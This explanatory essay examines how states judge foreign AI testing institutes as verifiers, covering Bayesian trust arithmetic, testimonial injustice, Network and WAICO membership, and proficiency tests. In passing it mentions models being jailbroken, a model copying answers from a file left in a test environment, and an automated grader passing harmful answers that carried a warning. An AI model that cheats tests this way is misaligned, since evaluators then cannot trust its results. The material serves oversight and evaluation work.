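# Which states' institutions are trusted to verify AI safety and set its standards

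## What verifiers and standard-setters do, and what it means to trust one

Since 2023, several governments have set up public institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Their findings also matter abroad, because a foreign health ministry may want to buy a tested model, or a foreign government may have signed an agreement that rules out models above some level of danger. Foreign officials have seldom watched the tests, so they have to decide how far to trust the institute. Their trust may depend on its competence, its independence, its access to the model or simply the power of the state behind it, and an institute can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

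Suppose that state A's institute reports that a new model from A's largest AI company has passed a dangerous-capability test. Its testers spent three weeks trying to get the model to coach a beginner through growing a pathogen, and the model gave them nothing they could not have found in a library. State B wants its hospitals to use the model. B took no part in the testing and has no copy of the model. It cannot easily repeat the tests because the company does not have to give it access, so it can either rely on the report or reject it.

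The answer matters more if A and B have promised each other restraint. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, states may refuse to limit their AI work when they cannot trust others to do the same, because a state that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. A deal between rivals therefore needs a verification method that both sides will accept.

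### Five jobs

A's institute is an evaluator, which means it tests models and reports the results, whether or not anyone relies on them. One real evaluator is the UK's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute.

A verifier is an institution whose findings others accept on whether a safety claim or a commitment holds. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check what states declare about their nuclear material. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, defines it more broadly as any ability of one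 party to attest to another's actions, with claims ranging from the properties of a training run to the results of a safety evaluation. Under either definition, someone else has to accept the verifier's word, so a state's institute can be a verifier for its allies but only an evaluator for a state that doesn't accept its findings, even if the staff and the report are the same.

A regulator can compel companies to follow rules. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that offer general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine them. A standard-setter writes, or votes on, the technical rules that others use to judge a system. The main international one for AI is SC 42, a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC in which national delegations vote. An accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines laboratories and declares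 them competent to carry out stated tests, but does not test AI models itself.

All five may have contributed to a "passed" result in A's report. A standard-setter may have defined what counts as a pass, an accreditation body may have vouched for the laboratory, and a regulator may have ordered the test. If B thinks the pass mark is too lenient, even flawless laboratory work won't make B trust the result.

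### Three questions

B's doubt about the report involves three questions: whether the institute can do the test (competence), whether it would report an unwelcome result (candour), and whether it saw enough to know (access).

They are separate because an institution can do well on one and badly on another. A first-rate laboratory may answer to a minister who wants the national champion to sell abroad. An honest and skilled laboratory may have had only four days with a version of the model that refuses most requests, and no access to the version that matters, which stays on the company's servers. Current methods also limit what even skilled testers can establish. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that present techniques for reading a model's inner workings cannot reliably verify those workings to other parties. A pass therefore means that testers looked for a danger and did not find it,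 and its strength as evidence depends on how long and how freely they looked.

Many of the ideal technical methods for verification do not exist yet, but Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers can often make up for this with more access, such as physical inspections of data centres.

This list closely resembles one from philosophy. Miranda Fricker's *Group Testimony?* takes from Edward Craig the idea of a "good informant", who has three features: she is likely to be right, nothing such as insincerity or withholding stops her from sharing what she knows, and an inquirer can recognise the other two features from some mark. Fricker's example is a person who can tell you whether a predator is coming because she is up a tree. Being likely to be right covers both competence (good eyes) and access (the tree). B's practical problem is the recognisable mark, since A's institute may deserve belief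 but have no way to show it.

Craig also distinguishes an informant from a mere source of information, such as a barometer. We trust an informant rather than merely relying on her, and she can let us down in a way that a barometer can't. Fricker's discussion suggests that rivals can trust each other as informants, because she accepts Richard Holton's argument that trust does not require goodwill. A separated couple with little goodwill left, for example, may still trust each other with the children. On Fricker's account, to trust someone is to rely on them to act competently and for the right sorts of reason. B can trust an institute in this way even if it dislikes the institute's government, provided that B has grounds to think the staff report what they find because it is their job.

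Some people would rather rely on a device than on an auditor. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes hardware that would attest to what a chip has computed, and calls this particularly attractive where the parties can't find an auditor they all trust. Expert estimates of its feasibility range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even a working device wouldn't remove the need to trust people, because the parties would have to audit the chips together for hidden backdoors.

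### The arithmetic of relying on a report

How much should a pass move B? Let *p* be B's confidence, before the report, that the model is safe; *s* the chance that a safe model passes; and *f* the false-pass rate, which is how often the institute reports that an unsafe model is safe. Bayes' rule gives B's confidence after a pass:

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

As an illustration, suppose B starts at even odds that a model is safe, a safe model passes 95% of the time, and the false-pass rate is 10%. A passing report then raises B's confidence that the model is safe to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.05), or about 90%. If B instead assumes a false-pass rate of 50%, the same report raises it only to about 66%.

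| False-pass rate B assumes | Confidence in safety after a pass | Confidence in safety after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |
| 24% | 80% | 6% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 95% | 50% | 50% |

If B lets hospitals use a model only when B is at least 80% confident the model is safe, B will allow this one only if it estimates the false-pass rate at below about 24%. At a false-pass rate of 95%, the report is worthless, because unsafe models pass as often as safe ones.

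B's distrust of the institute makes little difference to how it should read a fail (right-hand column), unless it thinks the institute is worthless. An institute that shades its results in favour of A's company has no reason to fail that company's model falsely. The incentive reverses when A's institute tests a model from B, so B should then worry about false fails.

Suppose B believes the institute would pass a dangerous model 50% of the time, but accepts that its methods miss only one dangerous model in ten. B must then believe that when the testers do catch a dangerous model, the institute reports a pass anyway about 44% of the time (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.44 ≈ 0.50). That is a strong claim about A. It may well be true, and B can look for evidence on it, starting with whether the institute has ever published a result that cost a national company money.

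The same goes for competence. Suppose outside experts give the institute 20 models they know are dangerous, and it wrongly passes only 2 as safe. If its true rate of missing danger were 50%, it would do at least that well only about once in 5,000 attempts, so B can no longer defend 50% by doubting the institute's competence. Proficiency tests, in which several laboratories examine the same item, can produce this kind of record. B could still defend 50% by doubting the institute's candour, since it presumably knew it was being tested, and no company's product depended on the result.

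This gives a way to tell whether B discounts an institute's results because of the institute's record or because it is from A. A discount based on the record shrinks as the record improves, while one based on country applies to any institute from A, whatever its record. B can check itself by changing only the country's name, keeping staff, methods, access and ownership the same, and seeing whether its assumed false-pass rate changes.

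A verifier's nationality does carry some information, because the country determines whether a tester who leaks a buried result goes to prison and whether a newspaper can print the leak. B may reasonably take that into account, but it should then name the feature that lowers its trust and lower its trust equally for every state that shares it, including friendly ones.

Misjudging a verifier's false-pass rate can hurt B most when the verifier is an ally. If B assumes a rate of 1% when the true rate is 10%, it will be 99% confident that a passed model is safe when it should be 90% confident, and so will understate the chance that the model is unsafe roughly tenfold.

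### Credibility deficit, from persons to states

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker 2007), a work of moral philosophy, says that a speaker suffers a credibility deficit when prejudice or error leads a hearer to give her less credibility than she should have, and a credibility excess when she gets more. The hearer's duty is to match belief to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Testimonial injustice is a credibility deficit caused by prejudice. Fricker's main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black defendant whom an all-white jury sincerely disbelieves although the evidence makes his innocence plain. In such a case, the hearer misses knowledge and the speaker is wronged as a knower. Prejudice shifts credibility up or down and seldom makes a hearer reject something obvious, but the shift is sometimes enough to cross the threshold for belief, as B's assumed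 rate did at 80%.

The idea was not entirely new in 2007. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) relays the criticism that Fricker gave too little credit to Black feminist scholars who had explored similar ideas.

Fricker does not count every credibility deficit as an injustice. In one of her examples, an ethicist looks up a man online, mistakes him for a medical doctor, and so innocently gives his view on ethics too little weight. The equivalent for B would be an official who thinks that A's institute is a small university centre, a mistake that a better briefing would correct. For institutions, it helps to use "credibility deficit" more narrowly, to mean that an institution is believed less than its competence and record warrant because of who it is or where it comes from.

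Fricker also distinguishes "incidental" from "systematic" injustice, and the distinction applies well to countries. Referees who look down on one research method do an incidental injustice, confined to their journal. A systematic injustice stems from a prejudice that follows a person through work, schooling, law and politics. If foreign buyers doubt a country's drug trials, food certificates and AI tests alike, whatever each laboratory's record, they probably distrust the country itself.

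Institutions can tell us things, and *Collective Testimony and Collective Knowledge* (Faulkner, 2018) counts states among the groups from which we learn, with a North Korean declaration about its missile programme as an example. Other parts of the comparison carry over less well. Fricker locates the deepest harm in an insult to someone's standing as a rational being, and it is hard to see how a government agency could have that standing. Its staff do, and the people its warnings would have protected can suffer the practical harm. B's own loss of knowledge still applies in full. An institute can also change what makes people doubt it, by publishing its methods or letting outsiders watch, whereas nobody should have to change their race or accent to be believed.

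The hearer changes too, since B's discount may be written into a procurement rule that no living official chose. Fricker partly allows for this in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, where she argues that public bodies such as the police and juries need the virtue of testimonial justice as much as individuals do. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, goes further and asks what justice would require of whole systems for gathering and assessing testimony. Those systems matter because the worst deficit, not being asked at all, leaves no trace in anyone's judgement. Fricker calls this pre-emptive silencing. Her example is Duwayne Brooks, the chief witness to the murder of Stephen Lawrence in London in 1993, whom the police at the scene largely failed to question. An AI institute outside the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation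 and Science, a group of government testing bodies, could be silenced in the same way if nobody asks for its results.

A serious objection to this argument is that distrust of a rival can be rational. James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war*, a standard work in international relations, holds that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. A's ownership of the institute, when A also wants to win the AI race, is some evidence that a pass may be false, whereas Tom Robinson's race was no evidence that he was lying. Reductionists about testimony would add that B owes A no initial credit. They hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony.

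The objection refutes the claim that all distrust of A is prejudice, and it justifies assuming a higher false-pass rate wherever A gains from a pass. But an incentive to lie gives B reason to doubt A's honesty, not the skill of its chemists. An ally with a company to promote has the same commercial motive to slant a result. Nor does the objection entitle B to ignore evidence. McWilliams's *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* quotes Fricker's definition of a prejudicial stereotype, which includes resistance to counter-evidence. If B still discounts the institute's results however many good ones it produces, the discount fits that part of the definition.

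The reductionist demand is harder for A to meet. A certificate from A's own accreditation body is more testimony from A, and so is a second pass from the same institute. If the institute gave a false pass because a minister wanted one, the minister will want the same result next time. B would be persuaded by something it can check for itself, such as a sample of the tests that its own staff rerun, or a report from a third state's institute that has no stake in the company.

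## Which institutions are accepted as partners today

An official in B who wants a second opinion from a third state's institute can start from lists that governments have drawn up. The Network has ten members, nearly all from rich countries. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in July 2026, has 38 signatories, mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. China also has a body intended as a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, but it is not a member of the Network.

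The Network's admission criteria affect what B can infer from membership. If the Network inspected laboratories before admitting them, B could assume a lower false-pass rate even for a member it had never dealt with. If the Network admitted members on political grounds, B could infer which members have good relations with each other, but very little about their testing.

### The Network's ten members

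The Network grew out of the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the leaders of ten countries and the European Union issued a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Six months later, on 21 November 2024, officials launched the Network in San Francisco. Its mission statement from that day (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) names ten founding members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is new to the list, and Germany and Italy are no longer on it.

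The Network's members planned to work together on research, testing, interpreting tests, and including countries at all levels of development. All four plans include the words "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". Members may share their evaluation results, but they have not promised to. Joining the Network does not make an evaluator a verifier, because no member has promised to accept another's findings.

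The mission statement contains no admission criteria. It describes the members as "technical organisations" and covers both AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices that facilitate AI safety and evaluation". A small unit inside a ministry could fit the second description. Some founding members had no institute to examine at the time of the San Francisco meeting. South Korea opened its institute six days later, France set one up in January 2025, and Australia announced one only in November 2025.

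The founders may have applied an informal test. The British, American, Japanese and Singaporean institutes already existed, and their staff could have formed a view of one another's work. But that would cover only four of the ten, and a private judgement is of little use to B, which can't see its basis.

Kenya's membership is the hardest to explain. Kenya was not part of the leaders' statement in Seoul. It joined a broader statement by ministers the next day, but so did India, Nigeria and Rwanda, none of which became a founding member. Kenya was on the list of initial members by September 2024, when the US government announced the San Francisco meeting.

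The network may have admitted Kenya for diplomatic reasons, since the United States, which hosted the launch, had designated Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024. It may also have needed at least one member from outside the rich world, because inclusion was one of its four aims. Both explanations seem plausible and both could be true, though the mission statement directly supports neither. Under either explanation, Kenya did not get in by showing that it could test models. Nobody asked Australia to show this either, so Kenya's admission is no evidence that Kenyan testers are bad at it.

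Germany, Italy and 24 other EU states are represented in the Network only through the European Union. The Commission's AI Office acts for the whole EU, which is some reason not to give member states their own seats, but France has one in addition to its share in the Commission's. A German tester who disagreed with the Commission about a model would therefore have no separate voice in the Network, although a French tester would.

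India is missing too, although it announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025. It is unclear whether India declined an invitation, never received one or never asked to join. Having an institute has been neither necessary nor sufficient for a seat.

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributing it to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". Britain and the United States, two of the Network's most important members, had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

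The new name is arguably more accurate. Measuring what a model can do is a technical job, but calling the model safe also requires deciding how much danger to accept, and the members have never agreed on that.

The same meeting made the United Kingdom the Network Coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology describes the job as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measurement, and mentions no power to vet or expel members. A coordinator can still have a lot of influence, for instance by proposing which joint tests the members run. If B already worries that British testers favour a British or American company, the UK's new role gives B another reason to check who designed a joint test.

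The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology listed the same ten members in December 2025, a year after the launch. The Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, and any state admitted there or later would slightly change the comparison with WAICO.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's closest equivalent to a foreign AI safety institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, around the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence a pivotal moment for the governance of frontier AI in China and credits leading Chinese thinkers on AI with building it. The UK's institute, by contrast, began as a government decision.

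The association is a coalition of existing organisations and has no laboratory of its own. Participants include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry. This mix makes the association neither a private group nor clearly part of the state, so foreign governments have trouble working out what kind of body they are dealing with.

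If the British institute quietly warned China that a Chinese model gives real help to someone growing a pathogen, the association's scientists would understand the warning at once. But the institute would not know whether those scientists could get the company to withdraw the model, or whether the warning would reach an official who could.

If the association announced that a Chinese model had passed a dangerous-capability test, B would need to know which member ran the test. The Shanghai AI Laboratory develops models itself, so it has an interest in the result that a university department might not have. B would therefore need a separate false-pass rate for each member, and perhaps for each pair of tester and model.

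This looseness may help, because scientists can sometimes keep talking when their governments have stopped, and a foreign institute may find it politically easier to meet professors than officials. But the more the association relies on its distance from the government, the less it can claim to speak for China. Singer and colleagues expect the association's handling of domestic challenges and geopolitical tensions to shape how people discuss frontier risks in China and abroad.

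Beijing could remove part of the doubt by publishing a mandate that states what the association may promise and to whom it reports. The association would then look much more like the kind of "government mandated office" the Network describes. It still wouldn't be entitled to a seat, because the Network has published no membership criteria.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO's members are states, and a state can join without having anyone who tests AI models. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the organisation in July 2025. According to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*, no country had formally announced its membership until 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 states signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

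RIA Novosti's *Russia and China Create an Organisation for Cooperation on AI* (2026) names the first 29 signatories. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed 16 July 2026 | Signed 30–31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (with Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
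| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

China's foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members, one more than these named signatories.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him telling a conference in Shanghai the next day that AI "cannot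 be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". His presence at the signing gave WAICO some standing, though it is not a UN agency.

WAICO's practical programme is mostly about development. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standardisation for European standards bodies, lists three priorities in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*: building members' AI capacity, matching AI suppliers with countries that need AI, and supporting the UN's work. China's economic planning agency and foreign ministry held a first working meeting with the signatories on 17 July. According to Yicai's *WAICO Promotion Meeting Successfully Held* (2026), the agenda was global governance, industrial cooperation and how to get the organisation running.

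WAICO has a role in standards. Interfax's *Russia Becomes Co-founder of the World AI Cooperation Organisation* relays the Russian government's list of WAICO's main functions, which are to align technical standards, make systems work together and encourage open-source development. The RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the founders belong, lists the same three in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Neither list includes testing models or checking whether states keep their promises, so WAICO is not currently an evaluator or a verifier. It coordinates standards but has not yet issued any that B could apply.

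That could change without a new treaty. According to SESEC, WAICO's Council, which includes all members, can set up subsidiary bodies and working groups. One of these could in principle take up testing. The think tank CEIAS argues that WAICO could make the models its members use safer if it encouraged stricter testing. It cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety rules) than comparable Western ones. So far, little in WAICO's published priorities supports this hope.

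WAICO's voting rules would help foreign governments believe the results of any test it ran. Anna Sytnik, a member of a Russian expert council on BRICS, the group of large emerging economies, describes the rules in *The Intellectual Majority*, a column for the newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote in the Council, which decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories joined and the two-thirds applied to the full membership, a decision would need 26 votes, so China could not pass one alone and any 13 members could block it.

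But China is better placed in the stages before a vote. The headquarters is in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, so it keeps the treaty and receives the ratifications. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the Council's chair and staff the secretariat, but they need not rotate the posts in a fixed order. Sytnik adds that the agreement does not provide for a permanent, independent body of scientific experts.

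The lack of an independent expert body may affect trust in standards more than location does. A delegate from Lesotho or Laos needs someone to explain what a draft technical rule would allow. Without independent experts, the delegate will probably depend on the secretariat or on whichever member has the most engineers.

WAICO's funding raises a similar concern. If the Council approves, WAICO may accept voluntary contributions from states, companies and individuals, but Sytnik finds no cap on any donor's share, no compulsory public register of donations and no separate procedure for conflicts of interest. A Chinese AI company could therefore become a major funder of the body that harmonises the standards its products must meet. Sytnik's criticism carries some weight because Russia is a founding member and she sees the organisation as a possible gain for her country.

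Another worry is that Waico needs no formal authority to shape how the world uses AI, as The Business Times' opinion article *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* contends. CEIAS suggests that Chinese norms spread as countries adopt cheap, openly available Chinese models. A health ministry that builds its systems on a Chinese model and sends its staff to China for training will probably find it natural to adopt Chinese test methods, whatever the Council has voted. President Xi Jinping has pledged 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The United States gains influence in much the same way when a country builds on American models.

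### From signature to membership

Most of WAICO's "founding members" have so far only signed its agreement, which for many of them is not binding until they ratify or accept it. The standing committee of China's parliament decided on 6 November 2026 to ratify it, as reported in Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement on Establishing WAICO* (2026). Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first state to ratify, according to Yicai's *Foreign Ministry: China First to Ratify the WAICO Agreement* (2026).

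Russia followed within weeks. Vesti.ru's *Agreement on Creating the World Organisation for Cooperation on AI Adopted* reported on 18 November that the Russian government had accepted the agreement and would notify China. The agreement's effective date is less certain. Klerk.ru's *Russia Becomes Co-founder of the World Organisation for Cooperation on AI* gives 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two.

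WAICO's 38 signatories show broad diplomatic interest, but the governments that ratify are the ones that will pay dues and send delegates. Those that ratify early will presumably also have the most say in the first appointments and rules of procedure.

WAICO members met in Beijing in November, at what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the organisation's first summit. Iranian delegates proposed an ethics department and asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and AI models. Iran made these requests as a country that wants to obtain AI, and they show why WAICO can attract states to which a group of AI testers would have little to offer.

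Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering an invitation when Sytnik wrote. Of the 11 BRICS members she counts, seven have signed, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not.

India has not joined WAICO, for at least two possible reasons. The university commentary site Ludovika points to the membership of Pakistan, which has relied heavily on Chinese weapons. Sytnik puts more weight on India's own ambition to represent the Global South, which it pursued by hosting the AI Impact Summit. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave members real influence over decisions. Both explanations could be true, but if rivalry with Pakistan is decisive, giving members more influence won't bring India in.

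### The two lists side by side

The Network's ten members are nine states and the European Union, through which another 26 states take part indirectly. That makes 35 states, compared with WAICO's 37 named signatories. Kenya is the only state in both groups, so together they include 71 states. The other 122 of the UN's 193 member states are in neither.

| Region | States with their own seat in the Network | Including those present through the EU | Named WAICO signatories | In neither |
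|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1 | 1 | 13 | 41 of 54 |
| Asia and Europe | 5 | 31 | 19 | 40 of 90 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 | 5 | 28 of 33 |
| North America | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 of 2 |
| Oceania | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 of 14 |
| All | 9 | 35 | 37 | 122 of 193 |

If seats through the EU don't count, the number in neither rises to 148. The unnamed 38th signatory would lower either figure by one.

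WAICO is much more representative of Africa than the Network is, but three-quarters of African states and more than four-fifths of Latin American and Caribbean states belong to neither. Nigeria and Mexico are among them. Hospitals and banks in these states will use the same models as those elsewhere, and the governments will have to rely on test results from groups they don't belong to.

WAICO is larger by population. Its 37 states have about 40% of the world's people, based on UN figures for 2024, and China accounts for more than two-fifths of their combined population. A Chinese estimate relayed by SESEC puts the states' share at nearly half of the world's people, which looks too high.

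In July 2025, the World Bank classified every state with its own seat in the Network except Kenya as a high-income economy. Among WAICO's 37, it classified only Brunei, Oman and Russia as high-income.

AI capacity is harder to compare, because American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable models, and the Network includes the United States while WAICO includes China. Among the Network's other members, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea all have serious AI companies or research laboratories, whereas SESEC judges the technological capabilities of most WAICO members to be limited. Russia is a partial exception, and its deputy prime minister Dmitry Grigorenko, quoted by Interfax, calls it one of the few countries with large language models of its own.

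Rich countries tend to have both more AI researchers and closer ties to Washington, so the Network would look much the same whether its founders had chosen members for skill or for alignment with the US. The informative cases are countries that meet one criterion much better than the other. Founders choosing for skill would surely have wanted China, and would probably have taken Germany and India before Kenya. Yet Kenya is a member, and none of the other three is a member in its own right. The EU's seat explains Germany's absence, and alignment can't, since Germany is an American ally. But China's absence and Kenya's membership both fit alignment better than skill. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that B should not treat a seat in the Network as proof of competence.

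WAICO's membership list is no better a guide to which institutions are accepted as partners. Any state may join, according to SESEC, so membership shows only that a government wanted to. No G7 or EU country has joined. Open membership can't make a state join a body that it sees as a rival's project. The law professor Magliveras (2026) describes WAICO as part of a contest between the United States and China that recalls the Cold War, in which becoming the world's "norms-setter" for AI is a prize.

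The states that belong to both camps could be useful to B, because two rivals might both accept an institute that has working relations with each side as a third party, or at least find it hard to dismiss as serving the other. Kenya is the only candidate for now. Singapore, which has a longer-established institute, would be another if it accepted its invitation. Kenya would still need to build its own record of tests whose results others can check.

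Political pressure may rule out this option before anyone tries it. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and became a founding member of WAICO a month later, which the agreement permits. But Sytnik reports that the United States has drafted a warning that states which also join the rival Chinese system could lose their place in the American coalition. The warning is only a draft and concerns Pax Silica, so Kenya would not lose its seat in the Network because of it alone. If the United States applied the same rule to the Network, however, Kenya, the only state on both lists, would have to choose between them.

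## How to test whether an institution is competent

Membership of the Network is weak evidence of skill, so B needs another way to find out whether A's testers are competent. Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water or alcohol in blood have long had to convince strangers of their competence, usually by earning accreditation and then taking regular proficiency tests.

### Accreditation and z-scores

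Accreditation bodies mostly judge laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration. Their assessors visit, watch staff run tests, and check training, equipment and records. The laboratory must show that its methods suit their purpose, state how uncertain its results are, and manage threats to its impartiality. It must also compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can.

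Accreditation covers only specified tests. A laboratory accredited to test for lead in water has not shown that it can test for pesticides in fruit, and an AI institute accredited to run multiple-choice chemistry tests would not have shown that it can test a model that can hack.

Assessors can establish that a laboratory is set up to get the right answer, but a proficiency test shows whether it does. The organiser sends the same material to many laboratories, which report their results without seeing each other's, and then gives each one a score:

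*z* = (result − reference value) / standard deviation

The reference value is the right answer, or the organiser's estimate of it, and the standard deviation is the spread the organiser expects among competent laboratories. By convention, a score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score between 2 and 3 in either direction is a warning, and anything further out requires action. If a competent laboratory's errors are random and follow a bell curve, it will score beyond ±2 about 5% of the time and beyond ±3 about 0.3% of the time.

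Passing one round of tests is weak evidence of competence, so laboratories take the tests repeatedly. Laboratories that analyse samples for the chemical-weapons inspectorate must keep passing them, and states that recognise each other's certificates also rely on such tests.

### Three institutes, 100 tasks

Suppose an organiser gives three institutes the same model and 100 hacking tasks, with a reference success rate of 40%. The sampling error is about 5 percentage points (the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 / 100).

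| Reported success rate | z-score | What a reviewer would do |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0.4 | Accept the result |
| 51% | 2.2 | Ask for the logs and settings, and watch the next round |
| 56% | 3.2 | Stop relying on the institute for this test until it explains the gap and passes a new round |

The institute that reported 51% may just have been unlucky. If ten competent institutes take part, there is a 37% chance that at least one scores beyond 2.

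The institute that reported 56% may be the best of the three, because its staff may have found a better way to prompt the model. The reviewer should read the transcripts before calling the result an error. If the model really broke into 56 of the 100 systems, it has that ability, whatever the other institutes found. If it copied the answers from a file left in the test environment, the institute failed to notice cheating.

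The direction of the error also matters to B, because an institute that scores a dangerous ability too low will tend to pass dangerous models, whereas the opposite error will tend to fail safe ones. B should therefore worry more about an institute that reports 24%, with a z-score of −3.2, than about the one that reports 56%.

The 5-point standard deviation may be too high, because it is calculated as if each institute had drawn its own sample of tasks, when all three ran the same 100. Suppose the model always solves 30 of them, never solves 50, and solves the other 20 half the time. The success rate is still 40%, but repeated runs would vary by only about 2.2 points, so a result of 51% would have a z-score of 4.9. However, competent institutes may reasonably choose different prompts and tools, and an organiser who wants to allow for that needs a larger standard deviation.

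### The Network's joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises, which give some idea of how large those differences can be.

| Exercise | Led by | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, general knowledge | 14, for general knowledge |
| Language exercise, February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests in five categories, plus cybersecurity | 10 |
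| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (hacking) | Two unnamed models in each part | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language, 119 hacking tasks | 9, for fraud and leaks |

Only the pilot came close to being a proficiency test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that the three leading institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on a set of school maths problems. Singapore at first measured 89.9% accuracy, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the gap to limits on answer length and to how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected figure was 96.2%.

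Singapore's first result has a z-score of about −9.5 and its corrected result a z-score of 1, measured against the average of the British and American results, with the British margin of 0.6 points as the standard deviation. Singapore's team deserves credit for finding and fixing the fault, as ISO/IEC 17025 requires laboratories to do. But it did so after seeing the other results, and on its own it would have reported 89.9% to B.

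The gap was larger on reading comprehension, where the British institute measured 73.3 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the American institute 82.7. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the American institute had told the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two had used basic ones.

This makes it hard to choose a standard deviation. If the organiser sets it at 5 points to allow for different prompts, all three reading results pass comfortably when compared with their average, but so does Singapore's faulty maths result, with a z-score of −1.1. It would be better to run one kind of test with the prompts, limits and scoring fixed in advance, to check whether staff can carry out a test correctly, and another in which staff make those choices themselves, to find out how much they can get out of a model.

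In the language exercise, the institutes mostly divided the work instead of repeating it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while the other institutes helped translate some 6,000 prompts and checked the answers in languages their staff spoke. Japan reran the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. For the other eight languages, B would have no second institute's results to compare with Singapore's.

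In the exercise, a language model graded every answer, and then native speakers graded them again. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than about 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the tested model had given a warning followed by the harmful information, and the automated grader had accepted the answer. An institute that relied on this grader alone would probably pass more unsafe answers in Japanese than in English.

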